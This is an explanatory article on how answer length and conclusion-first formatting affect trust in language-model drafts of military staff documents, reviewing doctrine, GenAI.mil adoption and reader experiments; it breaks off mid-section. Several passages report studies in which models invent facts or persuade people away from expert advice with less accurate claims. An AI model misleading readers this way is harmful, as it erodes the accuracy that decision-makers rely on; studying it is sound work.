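# Answer length, conclusion-first formatting and trust in machine-drafted military documents

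## What is a machine-drafted military product, and what is the bottom-line-up-front rule?

A machine-drafted military product is a staff document, such as a summary, report, estimate or briefing, whose first draft came from a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes on request. A person usually edits the draft, and a person signs or presents it. In the United States the practice spread quickly after December 2025, when the Defense Department opened a portal called GenAI.mil to its service members, civilian employees and contractors.

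The best-known convention for military staff documents is "bottom line up front" (BLUF), which puts the conclusion, recommendation or request first to save busy readers time. In a machine draft, the reader therefore sees the model's answer before the evidence for it, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. One worry is that a long, well-organised draft raises a reader's confidence without being more accurate. Another is that putting the conclusion first makes a wrong draft harder to reject. If either worry is justified, a fixed length limit or an evidence-first format might help. No published experiment appears to have tested conclusion-first machine drafts on serving officers, so most of the evidence comes from other readers doing other work.

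### The documents and their readers

Five kinds of document come up repeatedly in discussions of machine drafting. They differ in who acts on them and how soon.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot report | The soldier, crew or watch post that saw the event | The watch officer at the next headquarters | Warns other units, sends help or asks for more detail |
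| Intelligence summary | The intelligence section | The commander, planners, neighbouring and higher headquarters | Changes patrols, surveillance or plans |
| Executive summary | An action officer, the staff member in charge of an issue | A general officer or senior civilian | Steps in, asks for the full paper or moves on |
| Running estimate | Each staff section, which updates it throughout an operation | Planners, the chief of staff, the commander | Judges which courses of action the unit can support |
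| Decision briefing | A planner or action officer, who usually presents it in person | The commander | Approves, changes or refuses the proposal |

The order of the parts matters most in running estimates and decision briefings, because they lay out the reasoning from facts to a recommendation. A spot report hardly has a conclusion to put first. The observer fills in set fields (in the Army's usual list: size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment), and the watch officer may act within minutes. A model that turns a radio message into those fields can get one wrong, but it has little room to add an argument. An executive summary is nearly all conclusion, and its reader may never open the full paper.

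### The rule and where it came from

Army Regulation 25-50, *Preparing and Managing Correspondence*, requires writers to state their main point, whether a recommendation, a conclusion or the reason for writing, in the first or second paragraph. It lists this and the active voice as the two essentials of Army writing. The test is whether a reader can understand the document in a single rapid reading.

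The rule took its familiar form in a campaign against bureaucratic prose in the 1980s. In 1986 the Army issued Pamphlet 600-67, *Effective Writing for Army Leaders*, with the same single-reading standard and the same instruction to open with the bottom line. *NCO Primary Leadership Subjects*, an undated U.S. Army course text for noncommissioned officers, makes "Put the main point up front" its Rule 1. It teaches writers to state the purpose first, then the main point, conclusion or recommendation. According to the text, the primary advantage is the time saved in writing and reading, a claim that has some experimental support among officers. The text also notes that its rules resemble those of the other services and of business textbooks, so BLUF is not unique to the military.

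The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Writing Course* gives the fullest explanation of why the conclusion should come first. According to the course, timid writers start with background, move on to discussion and reach the point last because they learned the material in that order. This slows readers, who have to collect clues as if in a mystery story. The course instead recommends the newspaper pattern, which puts the most important information first and the least important last.

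This reasoning assumes that the writer worked through the evidence before reaching a conclusion, then put the conclusion first for the reader's benefit. *The Tongue and Quill* (2015), the U.S. Air Force's handbook on writing and speaking, makes the same assumption. It divides the work into seven steps, and the writer settles the bottom line in the fourth, after doing research and assembling support. A writer whose research leads to an unexpected conclusion should change the bottom line and leave the data alone. With a machine draft, possibly nobody on the staff has done this work. The conclusion still comes first, but the reader can no longer take its position as a sign that a colleague worked through the evidence to reach it.

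In its course for sergeants, the U.S. Army advises, "If no single key idea stands out, create one", so that the paper does not wander. A sergeant who follows this advice knows how well supported the idea is, but a commander reading a model's draft produced under the same instruction may have no way to tell whether the top line is a finding or a sentence written to fill the space.

### Formats that hold the conclusion back

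The military writing guide *The Tongue and Quill* allows several exceptions to the bottom-line-up-front rule, under the heading "get your bottom line up front (most of the time)". With a hostile audience, a writer may present the support first and end with the bottom line, since readers who reject the conclusion at once may never reach the argument. On a controversial topic, a writer can begin with the history of the problem, which starts everyone on neutral ground. The guide warns that both approaches are advanced techniques that will confuse the audience if the writer handles them badly.

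These exceptions all concern persuasion. The U.S. Air Force handbook recommends putting evidence first when the reader might resist a conclusion that the writer believes is right. It does not recommend this order to help readers catch a wrong conclusion, which is the use that matters for machine drafts. The handbook offers no evidence on whether one order can serve both purposes, which is an empirical question.

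The staff study is a different case, because there the late recommendation is part of the standard form. A staff study sets out a problem and possible solutions for a decision-maker. In the handbook's outline it runs as follows:

1. the purpose, meaning the problem;
2. the background, with facts, assumptions and the criteria for judging solutions;
3. the discussion, with each option's advantages and disadvantages;
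4. the views of others with a stake in the matter;
5. the recommendation, in a single sentence.

Even when listing options, skilled writers often put their preferred one last. An accident report may similarly describe the mishap first, then the contributing factors, and finally the board's finding on cause.

Army planning formats also vary in where they put the conclusion. In the 2014 edition of Field Manual 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*, the generic running estimate starts with the situation and mission, moves through courses of action, analysis and comparison, and ends with the recommendation. In the same edition's decision briefing, the briefer gives the problem and the recommendation in the introduction, then works through facts, assumptions, options and their comparison, and repeats the recommendation when asking for a decision. A staff that puts evidence before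 conclusions in a machine-drafted estimate would therefore be following an existing Army format, but doing so in a memorandum would break a regulation. A unit that builds a template on either 2014 format should check it against the edition in force.

For intelligence analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic products, calls for a clear main message up front. Leading with the main point is also the first rule of a 2008 style manual for civilian analysts, which Saylor Academy offers to students. The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. It gives numerical ranges for words of likelihood, and in the 2015 text "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. A product that meets the directive therefore leads with a conclusion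 whose strength and basis the reader can look up. A machine draft can easily copy this form, but readers have to check separately whether its "likely" reflects anything like a 55 to 80 per cent chance.

### How far machine drafting has spread

GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini as its first model. When the second Trump administration took office, before the portal opened, roughly 80,000 people were using AI, according to James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). In February 2026 the department announced that the portal had passed one million unique users in two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). The figure reached 1.5 million by June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley,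 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

After that, the official figures conflict. On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them "pretty much every day". Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure from a senior official that was higher than Mazol's all-time total. The two cannot both be current counts of the same thing. Mazol's total may be out of date, since Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, noted that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, had already given 1.7 million at the end of June. By Mazol's figures, more than half the workforce has tried the portal and about one person in six uses it almost daily. These are counts of people, though, and don't show how many memoranda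 or estimates began as machine text.

On 31 August the department announced two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), although MeriTalk had described Grok as already on the platform in February. Anthropic's Claude was also meant to join, but the plan collapsed after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected to lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. The three available models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, where much intelligence reporting circulates.

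Public accounts suggest that people use the portal mostly to draft routine office documents. OpenAI listed summaries of policy documents, contracting papers, internal reports and compliance checklists among the intended tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages, while some officials doubted the integrity of its results, citing invented content and bias. Some of the output goes outside the department. Hale reported in June that Pentagon officials spoke openly of using AI to generate reports to Congress.

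The best-known claim about an operational document is that an agent, meaning a model set up to carry out a particular job, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, made the claim at an industry conference in November 2026, according to MeriTalk. He said his team had built the Spot Report Agent for the White House task force on the football World Cup, and that it gave officials more time to coordinate a response. He also said another agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Both figures measure speed and come from Hetrick, whose team built the tools. MeriTalk's report includes no count of errors before or after, and no estimate of how long a careful reader would need to check a 90-second draft.

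### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

Officials who say that staffs "trust" a tool may mean any of several things, which experiments measure separately. *Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how far they trust the system, for example on a scale of one to seven. *Reliance* is how far the reader's decision follows the machine's answer, and researchers measure it by observing what the reader does. The two can differ, as when an officer with serious doubts about a summary signs it anyway because the briefing is in an hour.

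To illustrate the other terms, suppose a staff officer asks a model ten questions, reads the answers and writes down how sure she is that each is correct. Seven of the answers are correct.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Her confidence (%) | 98 | 85 | 93 | 70 | 95 | 90 | 65 | 80 | 92 | 82 |

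*Calibration* is the match between her confidence and how often the answers are right. Her average confidence is 85 per cent and the answers are right 70 per cent of the time, so she is overconfident by 15 points. (Strictly, calibration requires a match at every level: of all the answers she rates at 90 per cent, nine in ten should be right. Ten answers are too few to check that, and the average gap has to serve.)

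*Discrimination* is how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which she was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. She was 93 per cent confident in answer 3, which is wrong, and more confident than that in only two right answers. She was more confident in five of the right answers than in answer 10, and in all seven than in answer 7. That makes 14 pairs out of 21, an AUC of about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

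Now suppose she acts on any answer she is at least 75 per cent sure of. Her reliance is then eight answers out of ten. Two of those eight, answers 3 and 10, are wrong. These are cases of *misplaced trust*, in which she confidently accepts a wrong answer from the machine. She also rejects answer 4, which is right.

A warning about the model's errors might lower her confidence in every answer by 15 points. Her average confidence would then be 70 per cent, the same as the share of answers that were right. But the ranking of the answers would not change, so her AUC would still be 0.67. With the same threshold, she would now use five answers, one of them wrong, and discard three that were right. A shorter draft or a different order of paragraphs could have the same effect by making her doubt every answer a little more. To raise the AUC, a format would have to lower her confidence in answers 3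 and 10 in particular.

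## Does a longer answer raise confidence when it is no more accurate?

Longer answers probably do raise confidence even when they are no more accurate, at least for short texts on subjects the reader doesn't know well. In the most direct test, members of the public had more confidence in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in that test are now old, and the long explanations were only about a hundred words, far shorter than a full running estimate. Experiments with newer models have had mixed results, and each changed something else along with the length.

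### An early warning from programmers

The worry about long, wrong answers goes back to ChatGPT's first year. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found that 52 per cent of the replies contained incorrect information and 77 per cent were wordier than the human answers. Stack Overflow had already banned ChatGPT's answers.

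Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They generally preferred the human answers, but chose ChatGPT's 35 per cent of the time and overlooked its errors 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked why they had preferred wrong answers, the programmers said the answers were comprehensive and well put.

The 52 per cent figure is historical, since GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date. The study also can't show that length made the answers more persuasive, because the researchers didn't vary it. ChatGPT's answers were also more formal and less negative in tone than the human ones, and either quality might have persuaded the twelve participants.

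### Nine versions of the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues deliberately varied answer length. They asked 179 people to judge 40 language model answers each, estimating the probability that each answer was right. The participants were native English speakers in the United States who had signed up online. 120 of them saw multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. The other 59 saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o mini.

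The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence, so the models' accuracy was only 50 to 63 per cent. GPT-4o mini scored 85 per cent on a larger sample of trivia.

For each question, the model wrote nine explanations of the same answer, one for each combination of three wordings of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. The researchers gave the model no instruction about length for the long version and told it to use as few words as possible for the short version. The bare version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

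| Model and questions | Long (median words) | Short | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

No one saw the same question twice, but across the group each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions. The long and bare versions therefore had the same answers and the same share of errors, so any extra trust in the long ones had to come from the text around the answer.

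Readers had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, and more in short explanations than in bare statements, with a Bayes factor of over 100. A factor of 25 means that the ratings were 25 times as likely if confidence differs between the two lengths as if it doesn't. Steyvers and colleagues count anything above 10 as strong evidence. With enough data, though, even a small rise in confidence can produce a factor over 100, so the factors are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The researchers plotted average confidence for each version but didn't state in their text how many points length added.

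The extra text didn't help readers to spot errors. Their average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with explanations of about a hundred words and 0.57 with nine-word statements that gave no argument, both close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The Bayes factor for the difference was 0.23, which means that the data were about four times as likely if the two formats were equally useful to readers as if they were not. Steyvers and colleagues call this moderate evidence for no difference.

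*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also found that readers only weakly distinguished correct chatbot answers from incorrect ones. For answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, they gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The researchers labelled some answers high-confidence and others low-confidence, regardless of whether they were correct, and these labels changed the ratings by about as much as correctness did.

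The three models that Steyvers and colleagues used are now old, and current ones would get many more of the questions right, so the study's error rates are out of date. The length effect is a finding about readers, and it could well hold for text from any fluent model. But readers can change, and someone who has used a chatbot at work every day since 2024 may have learned to discount its long answers. We can't tell from the study whether this has happened.

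### What the longer versions added

One of the published examples shows that the versions differed in more than word count. The question was what a moving cart and a stationary one have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer is velocity. In the short "not sure" version, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities, then contradicted the answer it was meant to explain and chose another option. In the long "not sure" version, it hedged at first but then settled on velocity, because carts that are stuck together must move together. A reader would have had good reason to be more confident in the long version. The example doesn't show how often this happened, and the flat AUC suggests that the extra reasoning seldom helped. Still, longer explanations usually have more content, so the experiment probably didn't isolate the effect of length.

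It helps to separate three things that a longer draft may add: words, reasons and facts that the reader can check. Suppose that a machine-drafted estimate says, "The bridge will carry our tanks." The model could lengthen this in several ways:

- **More words.** "Following a comprehensive review of all available information, the bridge is assessed as fully capable of carrying our tanks." The reader learns nothing new.
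- **More reasons.** "The bridge will carry our tanks because it is a modern concrete structure on a main road, and heavy lorries use it every day." This may be true, and it sounds like engineering, but a commander at a desk can't test it.
- **More checkable facts.** "The bridge will carry our tanks. The engineers' report of 4 March gives its limit as 60 tonnes, and each tank weighs 67 tonnes." Now anyone who reads to the end can see that the first sentence is wrong.

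The three versions are of similar length, but only the last gives the reader a way to catch the error. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the short explanation added a reason to the bare statement, and the long one added both more words and more reasons. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of padding. It also didn't test the effect of citing sources, because readers had no references to look up.

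### Explanations and sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately and together. They recruited 308 adults in the United States and gave each eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from Theta, a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance with GPT-4o. Half of these answers were wrong. Some answers stood alone, some came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both. Participants then gave their own final answer to each question.

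The table gives the share of cases in which participants ended up agreeing with Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one.

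Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar effect for reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so sources helped readers tell the two apart. Even so, readers who had sources but no explanation agreed with more than two-thirds of Theta's wrong answers.

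Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer, participants wrote one down 65 per cent of the time if the answer came without an explanation and 28 per cent of the time if it came with one. On a military staff, this could matter as much as the change in agreement, because many errors are found when a commander asks the drafter a question.

Whether more reliance helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose Theta had been right nine times in ten, and people had still accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Out of 100 bare answers, they would have accepted about 8 wrong ones and rejected about 30 right ones. With explanations, they would have accepted about as many wrong ones (8.3 instead of 7.8) but rejected only about 20 right ones, and they would have ended up with the correct answer 72 times instead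 of 63. The assumption is rough, since people would probably treat a better system differently, but the example shows why an organisation with a good model might reasonably want persuasive drafts. An average can still mislead that organisation, because one accepted error about a minefield can matter more to a commander than ten good summaries that the staff needlessly rewrote.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes just under half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70 per cent of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions,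 which may have been unusual in other ways. But the result fits the bridge example. Extra text can help readers find an error if it contains a fact that conflicts with the answer, and a blanket instruction to shorten a draft might remove that fact along with the padding.

Sources only help in the same way if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they had clicked and 24 per cent if they hadn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful people, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Kim and colleagues used real links that mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, and they warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

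There is some evidence that citations can raise trust even when readers don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, but those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less. Checking may have exposed weak answers, or people who already had doubts may have been the ones who checked. The paper favours the second explanation. Under either one, a reader who opens none of the citations gains confidence without learning whether the answer is right.

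In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, and chose the one they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Information about sources raised trust more than anything else did, but only on factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored it on subjective ones. If officers behave similarly, references would influence them most in the factual parts of an estimate, such as fuel states or bridge limits, and least in the recommendation, which BLUF puts first.

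### Results with newer models

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined answer length using GPT-5 outputs generated in August 2025. The readers were closer to a military staff than most, as they were 24 professionals from finance, health care, public administration, logistics and other fields, some in senior posts. Each read 15 short reasoning problems from a modified version of a well-known test of critical thinking. Each problem came with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and the participants judged whether the output was correct. Eight of the outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the analysis unchanged and inserted an error in the conclusion.

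The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds. The table shows their estimates of how often readers judged each kind correctly, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of output | Caught a planted error | Accepted a correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42) | 72% (53 to 85) |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71) | 81% (72 to 88) |
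| Long | 31% (17 to 49) | 80% (54 to 93) |

The table offers weak evidence that readers do best with a medium-length text and that very short outputs are as risky as long ones. Friedman and colleagues predicted the advantage for medium length before they ran the study, which counts in its favour. However, the intervals are wide, and the medium group's interval overlaps those of both the short and long groups.

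The bigger problem is that only seven outputs were wrong, about two at each of the three lengths. The researchers also grouped GPT-5's outputs by length afterwards instead of writing each output at all three lengths, so the medium group contained different problems from the others. If one of its errors was easy to see, that alone could have produced much of the difference. The analysis allowed for some problems being harder than others, but with so few wrong outputs it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of an easy problem.

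The planted errors were also unusual. The analysis was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so a careful reader could catch the error by noticing that the two didn't match. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A model's real mistakes often run through the reasoning as well, which leaves no such mismatch to notice. The study also measured participants' accuracy but not their confidence, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that length raises confidence. Even the study's shortest output, at 42 words, was longer than a typical short explanation in their experiment.

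*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an experiment on personalisation, provides the clearest contrary result. In it, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that faced flooding and planned to build a barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and how confident they were in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant, running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they answered again.

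The assistant made the same arguments to every participant but varied its style. It was warm with some, using praise and emojis, and neutral with others. For some it also explained its points with analogies from their job or hobbies, which lengthened the average answer from about 98 words to about 119.

| Assistant's style | Average words per answer | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) |
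|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 98 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, tailored | 119 | 4.4 |
| Warm, not tailored | 98 | 4.0 |
| Warm, tailored | 119 | 8.2 |

The most persuasive assistant was a plain one that gave the shorter answers. When the researchers added answer length to their statistical model of persuasion, its standardised coefficient was −0.064 (p = 0.38). Longer answers therefore went with slightly less persuasion, but if length had no effect, chance would still produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 38% of the time. Within each of the four groups, people who received longer answers were no more or less persuaded than the rest.

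This null result comes from a recent model and a fair number of people, but the design can't settle whether length raises confidence. The extra length came from analogies to the reader's own life, which added no information about the flood barrier and may have weakened the argument or put people off. Yazan and colleagues say they can't separate length from the tailoring that caused it, and they call for studies that match answer length across conditions. The difference in length was also small, at 21 words. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the median GPT-3.5 explanation grew by 81 words between the short and long versions, about four times as much. If each extra word had the same small effect in both studies, the effect of 21 words would be much harder to detect.

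The studies also measured different outcomes. Steyvers and colleagues asked whether an answer was right, while Yazan and colleagues measured how far an assistant could move people away from expert advice. The assistant did this well in every style. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, 57 per cent rejected it after the conversation, so answers of about a hundred words were long enough to change most of their minds. But the problem was fictional and neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, so the experiment couldn't have detected misplaced trust even if longer answers had caused it.

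## Why does length persuade, and why do machine drafts run long?

Long drafts persuade largely because readers take the amount of argument as a sign of its strength, especially when they have little time or reason to check it. Machine drafts run long partly because developers train models on human preferences, which tend to favour longer answers, and partly because answers tend to be wordier when model uncertainty is high. The evidence about readers is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. The evidence about models comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, so it may not apply to the models that staffs use now.

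### Counting arguments

Counting arguments takes much less effort than judging them. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that people may learn a rule that length implies strength if the strong messages they have met were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. They cite a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo as support. In it, people who seemed to be following such rules agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three.

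The rule makes some sense with human writers, because a colleague who found nine reasons has probably done more work than one who found three. A language model can write nine reasons as easily as three, so the number of reasons is weak evidence of the work behind a draft.

Readers don't always judge an argument by its length. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the quality of the arguments mattered most when an issue affected readers personally, and the expertise of the source mattered most when it didn't. The study varied expertise, not length, but the same pattern may apply to length. If so, a commander about to send troops over a bridge would weigh the reasons, while an officer reading the day's twentieth summary might only notice how many reasons it gives.

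Recent experiments suggest that the number of factual claims matters more than the number of words. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

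The extra facts were less reliable. The table gives the share of claims that the fact-checking process rated as accurate.

| Model | Other instructions | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The false claims were probably a by-product and not the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A staff officer who asks for a more detailed draft risks getting one that is both more convincing and less accurate.

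However, the models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and a staff document is not a conversation. Added facts may also have less effect in a written document.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with elite competitive debaters. The models' replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. The researchers then limited some models to about 55 words a reply and delayed their replies by about 92 seconds to match human writing speed. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, the persuasive effect fell by about 4 points, and these models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of shorter replies. But when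 the researchers analyzed word count and number of claims together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

Participants hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. A checkable fact can expose a wrong answer, as in the example of the 60-tonne bridge, but only if the reader checks it.

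Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why including more claims makes a text more persuasive. Each claim may persuade readers a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. Readers may also be responding to the number of claims itself.

### Empty explanations

If readers respond to the form of an argument, an explanation with no content might work as well as a real one. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic test. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first, giving some no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

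| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but when the favour was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

The evidence for this famous result is weak. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 per cent, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran similar experiments at copying machines and didn't reproduce the finding. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much more modest claim than business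 books usually make.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to staff work. The researchers collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only an instruction to return it to Room 238, which didn't exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form. The numbers are again small, and returning a sheet of paper may be less trouble than finding out who wants it. Still, the result suggests that office staff are more likely to act on a senseless document when its format is familiar, and language models copy formats well.

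Tests with software have had mixed results. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a program that recommended food. Some saw real explanations, some empty ones and some none. The researchers concluded that empty explanations "may indeed" produce trust similar to that from real ones. Their caution was appropriate because each group had only about ten people.

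Other studies found that explanations can reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it offered bogus explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations didn't raise reported trust at any level of accuracy, and they lowered trust in the most accurate system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations of a trustworthy software agent's choices reduced trust in it compared with no explanation. The paper suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex, but it didn't test this.

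The evidence that empty text persuades is therefore weaker than the evidence that making many claims does. Explanations that are wrong but full of content are probably more dangerous than empty ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

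### Spelling out the possibilities

A longer draft can also make an event seem more likely by listing the ways in which it could happen. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge the probability of a description of an event and not of the event itself. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of support, written *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is

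s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually think of more support for a possibility when a description names its parts than when it names only the whole. For example, they tend to give "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" a higher total probability than "natural causes", although the two cover the same deaths.

Suppose a planner reads, "The river crossing may be late." If she gives "late" a support of 4 and "on time" a support of 6, she puts the chance of a delay at 40 per cent. A longer draft says the crossing may be late because of enemy artillery, a broken bridging vehicle, high water or some other cause. If this raises her support for "late" to 6 while "on time" stays at 6, she puts the chance at 50 per cent, though the actual risk is the same.

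She is sometimes right to revise her estimate, since the list may remind her of a danger she had overlooked. The distortion arises when a draft describes four kinds of delay in detail but covers a punctual crossing in half a sentence. Describing both outcomes in detail would partly cancel the effect. The effect also depends on the listed items being alternatives. If they are instead steps that must all happen, each added step makes the forecast less likely to come true, however convincing the story becomes.

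Tversky and Koehler developed the theory to explain judgments about short descriptions, so applying it to a machine-drafted estimate is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems reasonable because models readily expand a single possibility into a list.

### What length should tell a reader

A rational reader would not ignore length altogether. Length is evidence if right and wrong drafts differ in how long they are. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds that a draft is right by

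P(this length | right) / P(this length | wrong).

The fraction is the share of correct drafts that are this long, divided by the share of incorrect drafts that are this long.

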